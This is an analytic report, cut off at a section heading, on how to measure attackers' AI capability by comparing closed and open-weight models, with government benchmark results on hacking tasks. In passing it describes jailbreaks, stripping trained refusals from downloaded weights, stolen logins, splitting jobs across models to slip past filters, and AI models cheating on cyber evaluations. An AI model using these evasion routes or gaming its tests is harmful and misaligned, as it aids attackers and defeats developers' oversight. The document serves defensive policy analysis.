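# Closed or open-weight models as the measure of AI attack capability

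## Why the choice of model matters when comparing attack with defence

An offensive baseline is the AI model, or the model's score on some test, that an analyst takes to represent what attackers can do with AI at a given date. Every comparison of AI-enabled attack with AI-enabled defence needs one. Current models can find flaws in software and write code that exploits them, and a bank or a ministry can use the same models to find its own flaws first. To judge who is ahead, the analyst compares the defenders' progress (for example, how many flaws they have repaired and how fast) with this baseline. But attackers do not all have the same AI. The strongest models run on the servers of a few companies, which decide who may use them and for what. Anyone can download somewhat weaker ones for free. A criminal with a downloaded model is less dangerous than an analyst would conclude from the companies'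 best scores, but an intelligence service with a way into one of those companies may be fully as dangerous as that.

### Closed models, open weights and their safeguards

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it responds to an input. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, so everyone else has to send requests to the developer's service. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and modify. People often call such models "open source", although most developers withhold the training data and much of the code. The closed frontier is the best score that any closed model has reached by a given date, and it has stayed ahead of open-weight models. Closed models hold the top ten places in the ranking in *Models*, a catalogue kept by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capability.

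*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that a developer cannot recall published weights once others have copied them, and that licence terms do little to restrain the people who hold the copies. It cites the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited.

Developers guard against misuse with model-level and system-level safeguards. Model-level safeguards are refusals trained into the weights, so a downloaded copy keeps them. System-level safeguards include classifiers that screen requests and answers, monitoring, account checks and bans, and they work only while the developer runs the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes both kinds for GPT-6 Astra, the first model that the company rates "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more reliably, and it declined 91.5% of requests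 on a set of jailbreak tests (attempts to talk a model out of its refusals), against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also added classifiers, after-the-fact detection of abuse and stricter limits for accounts it considers risky. If OpenAI published Astra's weights, the trained refusals would be the only one of these safeguards included in a downloaded copy.

Model-level safeguards are still in place when someone downloads an open-weight model, but that person may be able to remove them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that people with access to the weights can often reverse refusal training easily, a process called refusal removal.

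### Four levels of access

"Closed" covers several levels of access. Unreleased internal models are the most restricted, since only the developer's staff can use them. OpenAI held back parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, and during that time almost nobody outside the company could use the model. Epoch AI notes that leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Published scores can therefore understate the capability of the best existing models.

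In a restricted release, a developer gives a closed model only to vetted users. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. DemandSphere, which tracks model releases, reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon went first to trusted cyber defenders, who get it without its cyber guardrails.

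The third level is the public service, which is open to anyone with an account but has safeguards. The same weights can be offered at two levels. According to the DeepLearning.AI article *Behold Mythos!*, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 are the same model, except that Fable 5, the version for general use, does not respond to prompts about security or biology and has some other limits. Similarly, the cyber scores that OpenAI published for Astra come from Daybreak Blue, the configuration for approved defenders, not the one ordinary customers receive. An analyst who charts such a score as "what attackers have" is confusing restricted access with public access.

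Downloadable weights are the fourth level. They are free to download, but running them costs money. According to Willison's *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (2026), GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 753 billion parameters and takes up 1.51 terabytes. That is far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the added risk from the largest open-weight models lies mainly with well-resourced actors, who can afford to run and retrain them. Z.ai co-authored that framework and has an interest in the conclusion. The framework also contains the main reason to doubt it, which is that a professional team can strip the safeguards from a model once and re-release the result, and people without that skill can then download the altered copy.

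Judging which attackers can plausibly reach which level takes judgement, but the outline is fairly clear. A lone criminal can open an account on a public service and can run a downloaded model, most likely one that somebody else has altered, on rented hardware. An organised gang can do the same at scale, replacing accounts as the developer bans them. It can also pay for the computing power that the largest models need and hire someone to retrain them. Neither can usually get access to restricted releases without stealing a vetted user's login. A state intelligence service has a better chance, because it can recruit someone inside a vetted organisation and may also have the cooperation of a developer in its own country.

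Someone who steals a model's weights, often on behalf of a state, can in principle reach all four levels. The thief can use a closed model, perhaps an unreleased one, as freely as a downloaded one. Nobody monitors its use, and the only remaining safeguard is its training to refuse harmful requests. Developers therefore protect the weights. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists stricter isolation and the encryption of checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights, among the measures for Astra.

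### Lag and level gap

Analysts describe the distance between closed and open-weight models in two ways that are easy to confuse. The lag is the number of months between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. The level gap is the difference in score between the best closed and the best open-weight model on the same date. One can stay fixed while the other grows. Suppose that the best closed model scores 10 points at the start, that this best score doubles every six months, and that open-weight models always arrive at the same score six months later:

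| Month | Best closed score | Best open-weight score | Lag | Level gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20 | 10 | 6 months | 10 points |
| 12 | 40 | 20 | 6 months | 20 points |
| 18 | 80 | 40 | 6 months | 40 points |

*Invented figures.*

The advantage of having access to the closed model has quadrupled within a year, although a headline that open-weight models "remain six months behind" would have been true throughout. The gap in capability is roughly the lag multiplied by how fast the closed frontier is moving, so faster progress widens it even when the lag stays the same.

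Epoch AI measured the lag and the level gap between open-weight and closed models from January to late May 2026 on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The lag averaged four months and the level gap averaged 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI used a lenient criterion, counting an open-weight model as having caught up once the closed one was no longer significantly better. If the open-weight model's estimated score has to be strictly higher, the lag becomes six months. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the best score on the index had risen almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with the change coming in April 2024. At a constant lag, that acceleration alone would nearly double the level gap.

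The lag and the level gap serve different purposes. A hospital that wants to know how long it has to replace old software needs the lag. Someone who wants to know how much worse an attack could be if a withheld model leaked this week needs the level gap.

### A baseline for each attacker

An attacker's baseline is the most capability they can get from any one model within reach, after subtracting what that model's safeguards block. A sensible attacker picks the model that is most useful with its safeguards in place, which may not be the strongest one. The table applies this rule to a lone criminal and to a state service that has stolen a login for a restricted release.

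| Model within reach | Capability | Blocked for the criminal | Left | Blocked for the state service | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted release | 90 | no access | – | 10 | 80 |
| Public service | 80 | 35 | 45 | 20 | 60 |
| Downloadable weights | 60 | 5 | 55 | 0 | 60 |

*Illustrative figures on an arbitrary scale; none is a measurement.*

No single model represents both the criminal and the state service. The criminal's baseline is 55, set by the downloadable model even though the public service is stronger. The state service's baseline is 80, but it drops to 60 on the day the developer notices the stolen login and cancels it.

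The criminal's case also shows that the choice of baseline depends on the closed model's safeguards and the level gap between the two models. The public service would be more useful to the criminal than the downloaded model if its safeguards blocked less than 25 points, which is the 20-point level gap plus the 5 points the criminal loses on the downloaded copy. So the closed model sets the baseline even for petty criminals if jailbreaks are easy or the level gap is wide. If the safeguards hold and the gap is narrow, the open-weight model does. Both conditions can be measured, but they change quickly.

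The rule is crude in at least two ways. First, the number of points that safeguards remove depends on the attacker. A filter that stops nine attempts in ten may defeat an impatient attacker but only delay one with many accounts. Second, an attacker can split a job, giving the innocent-looking parts to a closed model and the rest to a downloaded one, and the combination may do better than either model alone.

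### The opening case for each baseline

The main reason to measure attack capability by the best closed models is that they give defenders early warning. A downloadable model will probably be able to do the same things some months later, and AISI describes the interval as a window in which defenders can prepare. Defenders who wait for the open-weight score to rise before acting lose that time. The closed frontier is also the safer assumption about the strongest attackers, those who might steal weights, penetrate a vetted organisation or have a capable developer of their own. But this measure assumes every attacker can freely use a model that most cannot.

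The open-weight score, by contrast, measures what anyone with enough hardware can use without a developer watching or cutting them off, now and in later years, since the copies remain. For this purpose, the score has to come from an altered version of the model. Tse and colleagues argue that developers should assess the capability that a well-resourced party could extract by further training, as well as the capability of the model as released. However, the score is a lower bound on what attackers have and gives little indication of what is coming, so a planner who relies on it alone will tend to learn of a new attack capability no earlier than everyone else.

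### Marginal risk, or "compared with what?"

The debate over releasing model weights met this problem earlier as a question of marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already allow. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) traces the recommendation to consider marginal risk to a policy brief, and *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned it into a method. An analyst first names the threat, including the attackers and their resources, and then describes the risk and the defences that exist without open-weight models. The analyst then looks for evidence of added risk, assesses how hard it would be to defend against, and states the assumptions. In one of the paper's examples, an open-weight language model can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but that accuracy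 alone does not show added risk if the same information is already on the internet.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of the analyses incomplete. In February 2024, they preliminarily judged that open-weight models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws. They knew of no case in which malicious users had managed such a search, and they assumed that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools. Models have changed so much since then that this judgement should carry little weight now. The method has held up better, as has one of their cautions about closed models. Looking for software flaws is not necessarily misuse, so a developer who monitors a service still has to distinguish defenders' requests from attackers'.

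Marginal risk is the difference that one release makes to what an attacker can do, whereas the offensive baseline covers everything the attacker can do. Both depend on which models the attacker can use, so marginal risk can only be assessed for a particular kind of attacker. A new open-weight model that is less capable than the best closed models adds almost nothing for a spy who already has access to one of them, but it may add a great deal for a criminal whose requests closed services keep refusing.

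### The models in question

Much of the evidence on this question comes from nine models, all released within about ten months. The dates for the two Opus models, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro come from Epoch AI, and the date for Astra comes from OpenAI's overview. The date for Mythos Preview is that of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The date for GLM-5.2 comes from *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). For Kimi K3, the table gives the announced release date of the weights, as reported by AISI. The date for GLM-5.3 is that of its announcement, as reported by SemiAnalysis. Z.ai published that model's weights only after vetted security partners had examined it.

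| Model | Developer | Access | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | Closed | 24 November 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | Closed | 5 February 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Closed, restricted release | 7 April 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | Closed | 23 April 2026 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | Open-weight | 24 April 2026 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | Open-weight | 16 June 2026 |
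| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | Open-weight | End of July 2026 (announced date for weights) |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | Open-weight, after a staged release | 14 August 2026 (announcement) |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Closed | 3 September 2026 |

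## How far DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed, and why evaluators disagreed

The Chinese company DeepSeek released V4 Pro on 24 April 2026, and by July there were three estimates of how far it trailed the best closed models. DeepSeek's own test results implied a lag of about two months. CAISI, the US government's evaluator, put it at about eight months, and AISI, its British counterpart, put it at five months on short hacking tasks. The disagreement matters because V4 Pro is a plausible baseline for what attackers can do with only downloadable models. The lag also affects the preparation window, which is the time defenders have before a downloadable model matches a closed model's capability. Defenders can barely schedule a software replacement in two months, but they may be able to complete one in eight.

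All three figures rest on the same simple arithmetic. Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests.

### CAISI's evaluation

On 1 May, CAISI (2026) published its results on the website of its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It ran V4 Pro on its own cloud-based chips and checked the set-up by reproducing one of DeepSeek's reported scores. It then compared the model with three closed ones on nine benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) in five domains.

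| Domain | Benchmark | V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% (partly estimated) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 74% | 73% | 79% | 81% |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 44% | 41% | 60% | 78% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 74% | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
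| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 46% | – | 63% | 79% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 97% | 90% | 92% | 100% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 93% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 92% | 94% | 99% |
| All | Combined score | 800 ± 28 | 749 ± 46 | 999 ± 27 | 1260 ± 28 |

V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6, then less than three months old, on all three mathematics tests and on FrontierScience, and came within a point of it on GPQA-Diamond. It trailed Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. CTF-Archive-Diamond has 285 difficult "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the solver has to break into a program to retrieve a hidden string. In PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, a model has to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of abstract puzzles, and CAISI used a version that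 only a few outside parties may have seen.

CAISI also compared V4 Pro's cost with that of GPT-5.4 mini, the only US model that was neither significantly weaker on public benchmarks nor significantly more expensive per token (a token is a short chunk of text, the unit in which developers charge). On tasks that both models solved, V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's. These figures use DeepSeek's list prices. An attacker who wants to avoid DeepSeek's servers has to pay for hardware instead, so the comparison is of little use for estimating the cost of an attack with a private copy.

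### From test scores to months

To calculate a lag, an evaluator must first place every model on one scale. This is hard because evaluators retire old benchmarks as models master them, and few models have been tested on the same set. CAISI's scale covers 35 models and 16 benchmarks, and V4 Pro was tested on nine of those benchmarks.

CAISI solves this with item response theory, a method from exam research. The method estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together, so that examiners can compare students who sat different papers. Here the models are the students and the benchmark tasks are the questions. In the simplest version, which CAISI uses, a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

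p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

The model's chance of success depends on the difference between its ability and the task's difficulty. When the two are equal, it succeeds half the time. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by the same amount on every task.

On CAISI's scale, a model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task, as CAISI explains in its later assessment of GLM-5.2. If one model solves a task 50% of the time (odds of 1 to 1), a model 200 points higher would solve it about 76% of the time (about 3.2 to 1), and a model 400 points higher would solve it about 91% of the time (10 to 1). GPT-5.5 scored 460 points above V4 Pro, which gives it 14 times the odds. It would solve about 93% of the time a task that V4 Pro solves 50% of the time, and about 60% of the time a task that V4 Pro solves 10% of the time.

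*How far behind is open-source AI?*, a tracker by yaroslavvb (2026), calculates the gap as D − T, where D is the open-weight model's release date and T is the first date on which any closed model had scored as high. CAISI judged V4 Pro similar to GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025. V4 Pro was released on 24 April 2026, so the gap is eight and a half months.

CAISI also draws a trend line through each country's successive best models and finds the US line roughly eight months ahead of the Chinese one. This compares countries, but it can stand in for a comparison of closed and open-weight models because the leading American models are closed and V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested.

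Estimates of a model's lag can differ depending on whether it is matched to a single closed model or compared with a trend line. With matching, an open-weight model that scores just below one closed model is paired with an earlier one, so a point or two can add months to its lag. A trend line avoids such jumps, but it assumes steady progress and fits badly after a sudden leap. For V4 Pro the two methods agree, and statistical noise makes little difference. If GPT-5 also scores near 800, the closed frontier rose by about 54 points a month between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so CAISI's 28-point margin of error equals about two weeks of progress.

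### Three benchmarks with half the weight

The main published criticism came two weeks later from the newsletter Interconnects. In *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) argue that V4 Pro's low combined score is due to the three benchmarks on which it did badly, and they object to each. CAISI gave V4 Pro only a subset of the hacking challenges and extrapolated its results on the rest. Nobody outside CAISI can inspect PortBench. CAISI also scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard.

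They are right about the influence of these tests. CAISI weights its five domains equally, and the benchmarks within each domain equally. Across the nine benchmarks that V4 Pro took, the hacking challenges make up a fifth of the total weight, ARC-AGI-2 another fifth and PortBench a tenth, so these three tests make up half.

But a good scale should produce roughly this result. All four models scored at least 90% on all three mathematics benchmarks, so those benchmarks cannot show which model is better, and any real difference has to show up on harder tests. CAISI also committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it did not pick the ones on which a Chinese model would look weak. The unusual scoring of ARC-AGI-2 applied to every model. PortBench is private, which is an advantage because no developer can have trained on it.

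The complaint about the hacking score is harder to answer. That score is the only cyber result in the evaluation, and V4 Pro's is partly an estimate made with the same formula that produces the combined score. This is a serious weakness for someone choosing an offensive baseline, because four fifths of the "eight months" has nothing to do with hacking and the remaining fifth is the least certain part. It may be tolerable in a measure of general ability. The simple version of item response theory adds to the problem by giving each model a single ability, so V4 Pro's score of 800 describes neither its excellent results in competition mathematics nor its mediocre results on hacking puzzles.

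CAISI has since changed its method. Its July assessment of GLM-5.2 left out ARC-AGI-2, added a second current hacking benchmark and used a separate scale for cyber.

Brand and Lambert also object to the software CAISI used to run the models, a basic loop with access to a command line and a fixed budget of tokens. Programmers use purpose-built tools such as Claude Code, which developers train their models to use. Brand and Lambert cite Bun, a JavaScript tool whose port to another programming language involved a million lines of changes, as evidence that benchmarks like PortBench understate what models can do. That seems right, but it applies to closed models too, and nobody has shown whether open-weight or closed models lose more from a basic set-up. Brand thinks open-weight models are closer to the frontier than Lambert does.

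### Why five months and eight can both be right

The obvious explanation for the difference between CAISI and AISI is that CAISI measured general ability and AISI measured hacking. CAISI's own work gives this some support. In July it matched GLM-5.2 with a closed model six months older on overall ability, but with one only four months older on cyber ability.

That explanation is incomplete for V4 Pro. The model scored no better than GPT-5.4 mini on CAISI's hacking challenges. AISI's results also vary by type of test. On a cyber range, a simulated network in which the model has to carry out a whole attack, V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been the best closed model for hacking. The lag on hacking alone therefore ranges from five months to seven or more. Differences in the tests' difficulty and length probably explain much of that range. A non-specialist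 could solve many of AISI's short tasks, while CAISI deliberately chose hard challenges and a cyber range requires many correct steps in a row.

The lag on cyber is not always shorter than the general lag. Epoch AI found a lag of four months on its general index in May 2026, but its *Open-weight models*, a page listing its work on the subject, gives 6 to 7 months for its cyber index in October. The two figures cover different dates and models, so they are not directly comparable, but they are a reason not to use a rule of thumb to estimate the cyber lag from the general one.

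An earlier CAISI evaluation shows how far apart the answers for one model can be. In November 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot had released on the 6th of that month. CAISI found it the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, and gave no lag in months. The published scores are enough to work out some rough ones against the two leading closed models in the comparison, Opus 4 from May 2025 and GPT-5 from August:

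| Benchmark | Opus 4 | GPT-5 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Lag implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 82.2 | 91.8 | 93.1 | None |
| GPQA (science) | 78.8 | 86.9 | 83.8 | About 3 months |
| Cybench (hacking) | 46.9 | 73.5 | 40.0 | At least 5½ months |
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 66.7 | 65.6 | 50.5 | At least 5½ months |

*Scores are percentages of tasks solved. The lags are calculated from these two closed models only; including others could lengthen them.*

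Which open-weight model was stronger depended on the hacking benchmark. OpenAI's gpt-oss beat Kimi K2 Thinking on Cybench, 49.5 to 40.0, but lost to it on CVE-Bench, 42.2 to 50.5. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) raises a similar objection to treating the gap as a single number, because that number doesn't show which capabilities the models have.

Results also depend on whether developers have seen the test. CAISI says V4 Pro roughly matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both about two months old, on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report. The gap appeared on tests that DeepSeek did not report. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones, and warns that its own figures may therefore understate the gap. An attacker's target is more like a private test, because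 nobody has trained the model on that company's network. On this point, CAISI's longer estimate of the lag is more credible than DeepSeek's shorter one.

The result can also depend on how many tokens evaluators let a model use as it reads, reasons and tries things. CAISI allowed one million per hacking challenge, counting most input tokens at a discount, and AISI allowed 2.5 million per attempt. In a Lyptus Research study described in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, raising GPT-5.3 Codex's budget from two million to ten million tokens increased the length of the hacking tasks it could handle from 3.1 to 10.5 hours of human work. If newer models make better use of a large budget, a tight cap will make open-weight models' lag look shorter than it is. AISI checked for this by raising its limit to 50 million tokens, and each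 open-weight model still matched the same closed ones.

The last complication is how to date a closed model. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025, and Epoch AI's data include both dates. Any lag measured against o3 is almost four months longer if counted from the announcement. Developers also have working models internally before they announce them, so every lag based on release dates understates how long ago a closed model first reached the level in question. CAISI's May comparison covered only publicly released models, so it left out Claude Mythos Preview, which was then in restricted release. Including it could have widened the level gap, but it would not have changed the lag, which comes from matching V4 Pro with GPT-5.

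### Epoch AI's series, and what people can run at home

Epoch AI has measured the lag for longer than the other evaluators, and its estimates have varied. An early one put open-weight models of any size 5 to 22 months behind. In October 2025 Epoch AI reported an average lag of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, and a gap of 7 points on its general Capabilities Index. The lag varied widely over that period. For a time in 2024 there was none, because Meta's Llama 3.1-405B scored on a par with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini.

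The May 2026 estimate of four months and 8 points is slightly higher, but it is not good evidence of a trend, because four months is well inside the earlier interval and Epoch AI had changed its method in between. In October it measured the time between the two frontiers at each score. In May it took the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May and found how long ago the closed frontier had last been low enough for that model to match. By this method the lag grows by a day for every day that passes without a better open-weight model. CAISI and AISI measured the lag on release day, when it is shortest.

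Both of Epoch AI's studies use the lenient criterion for catching up. In May, this required the open-weight model to come out ahead in at least 5% of repeated re-estimates of the scores. V4 Pro has little effect on the results because it came out five weeks before the period ended and Epoch AI's table of scores had no index value for it. The four-month figure describes the models that led before V4 Pro, so it does not contradict CAISI's eight months.

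V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, about twice as many as GLM-5.2, so few people could run it at home. In August 2025, Epoch AI asked how soon the best models' capabilities reach a computer an ordinary person might own, using a single top-end gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 as the standard. The best models that fit on that card matched the closed frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. None of them had more than about 33 billion parameters, a fiftieth of V4 Pro's size.

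For a lone attacker who wants to leave no trace with a cloud company, this lag is more realistic than any figure for V4 Pro, but it is probably too short. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, and the study used benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and user preference. It did not test hacking, where a small model may well do worse.

*Who Does Withholding Delay? (2026)* distinguishes the lag at release from the time a given actor needs to find an adequate substitute for a closed model, and both from the actual use of the model in attacks. Evaluators have measured only the lag at release. A skilled group might find a substitute sooner, for example by stealing access, and a disorganised one might take months to start using a model it could have downloaded on the first day.

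### Converting months into capability

A doubling time turns a lag into a gap in capability. If capability doubles every D months and open-weight models follow L months behind, the closed frontier is ahead by a factor of

2^(L/D)

This holds because an open-weight model today matches the closed frontier of L months ago, and the frontier has doubled L/D times since then.

For hacking, D can come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026. AISI estimated how long each task in its collection would take a human expert, timing real experts on just over a third of them. It then calculated the length of task that each model completes 80% of the time within 2.5 million tokens, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the best models, this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Leaving out any one model gave estimates between 4.1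 and 5.0 months, and results from METR, a non-profit that measures the same thing for software engineering, imply 4.2 months. In November 2025, AISI had estimated eight months.

| Doubling time | Closed frontier's advantage at a 5-month lag | At an 8-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 months | 2.3 times | 3.9 times |
| 4.7 months | 2.1 times | 3.3 times |
| 5.0 months | 2.0 times | 3.0 times |
| 8.0 months (estimate of November 2025) | 1.5 times | 2.0 times |

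If the best closed model can reliably complete hacking tasks that take an expert an hour, a model five months behind can complete tasks that take about 29 minutes, and a model eight months behind can complete tasks that take about 18. The five-month estimate is more reliable because its lag and doubling time both come from AISI's short hacking tasks. The eight-month estimate combines a doubling time for hacking with a lag measured mostly on other subjects, so it is right only if V4 Pro was also eight months behind on hacking.

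The Lyptus study provides an independent check. It used 291 tasks, and according to Jack Clark's newsletter *Import AI 452*, ten offensive security professionals helped calibrate the task times. The best closed models succeeded half the time on tasks that take an expert 3.2 hours. GLM-5, the open-weight model that Z.ai released in February 2026, trailed by 5.7 months. No leading closed model came out 5.7 months before that release, in late August 2025, so the figure probably comes from a trend line rather than a match with one model. The Decoder reports that the doubling time since 2024 is also 5.7 months. Because the lag (L) equals the doubling time (D), the closed frontier is ahead by a factor of exactly two, close to the 2.1 from AISI's figures for V4 Pro.

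Two groups with different tasks and different open-weight models arrived at about the same factor, which is some reason to believe it for early 2026. It is probably too low for later in the year. AISI estimated the doubling time at 4.7 months in February, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then came out well above the trend. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a rapid advance since April. With their cyber safeguards disabled, the two models broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. If the doubling time has fallen to, say, three months, the same five-month lag leaves open-weight models behind by a factor of 3.2.

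## Government hacking tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

Two new open-weight models overtook DeepSeek V4 Pro within three months. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to users on 16 July and promised to release the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI tested how well both models could hack. AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the closed frontier, a shorter lag than in 2025. But on a test of writing attack code, the best closed models scored more than twice as high as either open-weight model. They also took full control of the target in about half the tasks, while neither open-weight model did so in any task.

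### AISI's short tasks and simulated network

For its July study, AISI gave each model 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws, working out how a finished program functions, and cryptography. A data analyst with little security training could typically solve 18 of them. Another 25 require about one to three years' experience in security, 19 require three to ten years, and eight require more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task. AISI has 96 such tasks but used these 70 so it could compare the results with those of older models.

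GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest closed models at hacking four months earlier. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which put it five months behind on these tasks. In AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months, so it had shrunk even though closed models were improving quickly up to February 2026.

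The upper end of the four-to-seven-month range comes from "The Last Ones", a cyber range that simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with a foothold in the network and must steal data from a protected internal database, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, getting about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older than GLM-5.2.

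AISI gives the range less weight than the short tasks because it has only a few ranges. A stall is also hard to interpret, because the model may lack the skill for one step or be unable to follow a long plan. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), by the security company Irregular, supports the second explanation. Irregular found GLM-5.2 technically comparable to Opus 4.6 on self-contained tasks. In its multi-stage attack scenarios, GLM-5.2 often completed an early stage but never finished a whole scenario, and Opus 4.6 did better. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggests in Import AI (2026) that open-weight models can look strong on the surface but sometimes generalise less well than closed ones. That may be true, but neither set of tests was designed to check it.

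The four-month lag on the short tasks is the better guide for an experienced hacker, who can take over when the model stalls. The seven-month lag on the range better fits a novice who needs the model to carry out the whole attack.

Both estimates may be slightly too long, because AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models and thinks it probably underrated them a little. AISI also reported in the same month that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Cheating could raise any model's score, open or closed, and so make the estimates less accurate.

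### What ExploitBench scores

CAISI also found GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, but its report includes newer closed models that AISI's comparison left out:

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

*Results from CAISI, July 2026.*

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests whether a model can write an exploit, code that uses a flaw to make a program do something its makers never intended. The test uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model receives a flawed version of V8 and the patch that repaired it, and has 300 turns to get as far as it can. Since every flaw already has a patch, the test is most relevant to people who are slow to install updates.

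A model earns up to 16 "flags" on each flaw, in five tiers:

| Stage | Flags | What the model has to do | Score if it stops here on every flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 2 | Make V8 run the flawed code | 12.5% |
| Trigger | 3 | Make the flawed version misbehave where the repaired one does not | 31.25% |
| Partial control | 4 | Read and change memory inside V8's sandbox, a walled-off area | 56.25% |
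| Escape | 5 | Read and change memory outside the sandbox | 87.5% |
| Full control | 2 | Redirect the program and run code of its own choosing | 100% |

*The percentages assume that all 16 flags apply to every flaw.*

The overall score therefore includes considerable credit for work that is of little use to an attacker. A model could get 31% without gaining any control over V8. The last flag, arbitrary code execution, matters most. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that in a browser, this is like taking over an entire tab. That is still less than control of the whole computer.

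Software checks the flags and changes the layout of V8's memory between rounds so a model cannot pass by copying in a known answer. Lee and Brumley found 429 submissions that relied on fixed memory addresses, and none of them earned credit. So cheating is less of a worry here than in AISI's own tests. But the benchmark doesn't require an exploit to get past security software or to work on an unknown version of V8. Lee and Brumley warn against reading the scores as success rates for real attacks.

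AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together and published the results on 23 July as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and never reached full control, while the most capable closed models reached full control on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that these closed models averaged 76.2% overall and that GLM-5.2 also never reached full control.

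The two institutes ran only some of their tests on Kimi K3 because of how Moonshot hosted it. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability is based only on ExploitBench and has a wider margin of error than their estimates for the other models. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence. AISI had planned to repeat its open-weight study with Kimi K3 once the weights were out, but its list of publications up to late October includes no such test.

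### Why GLM-5.2 has two scores

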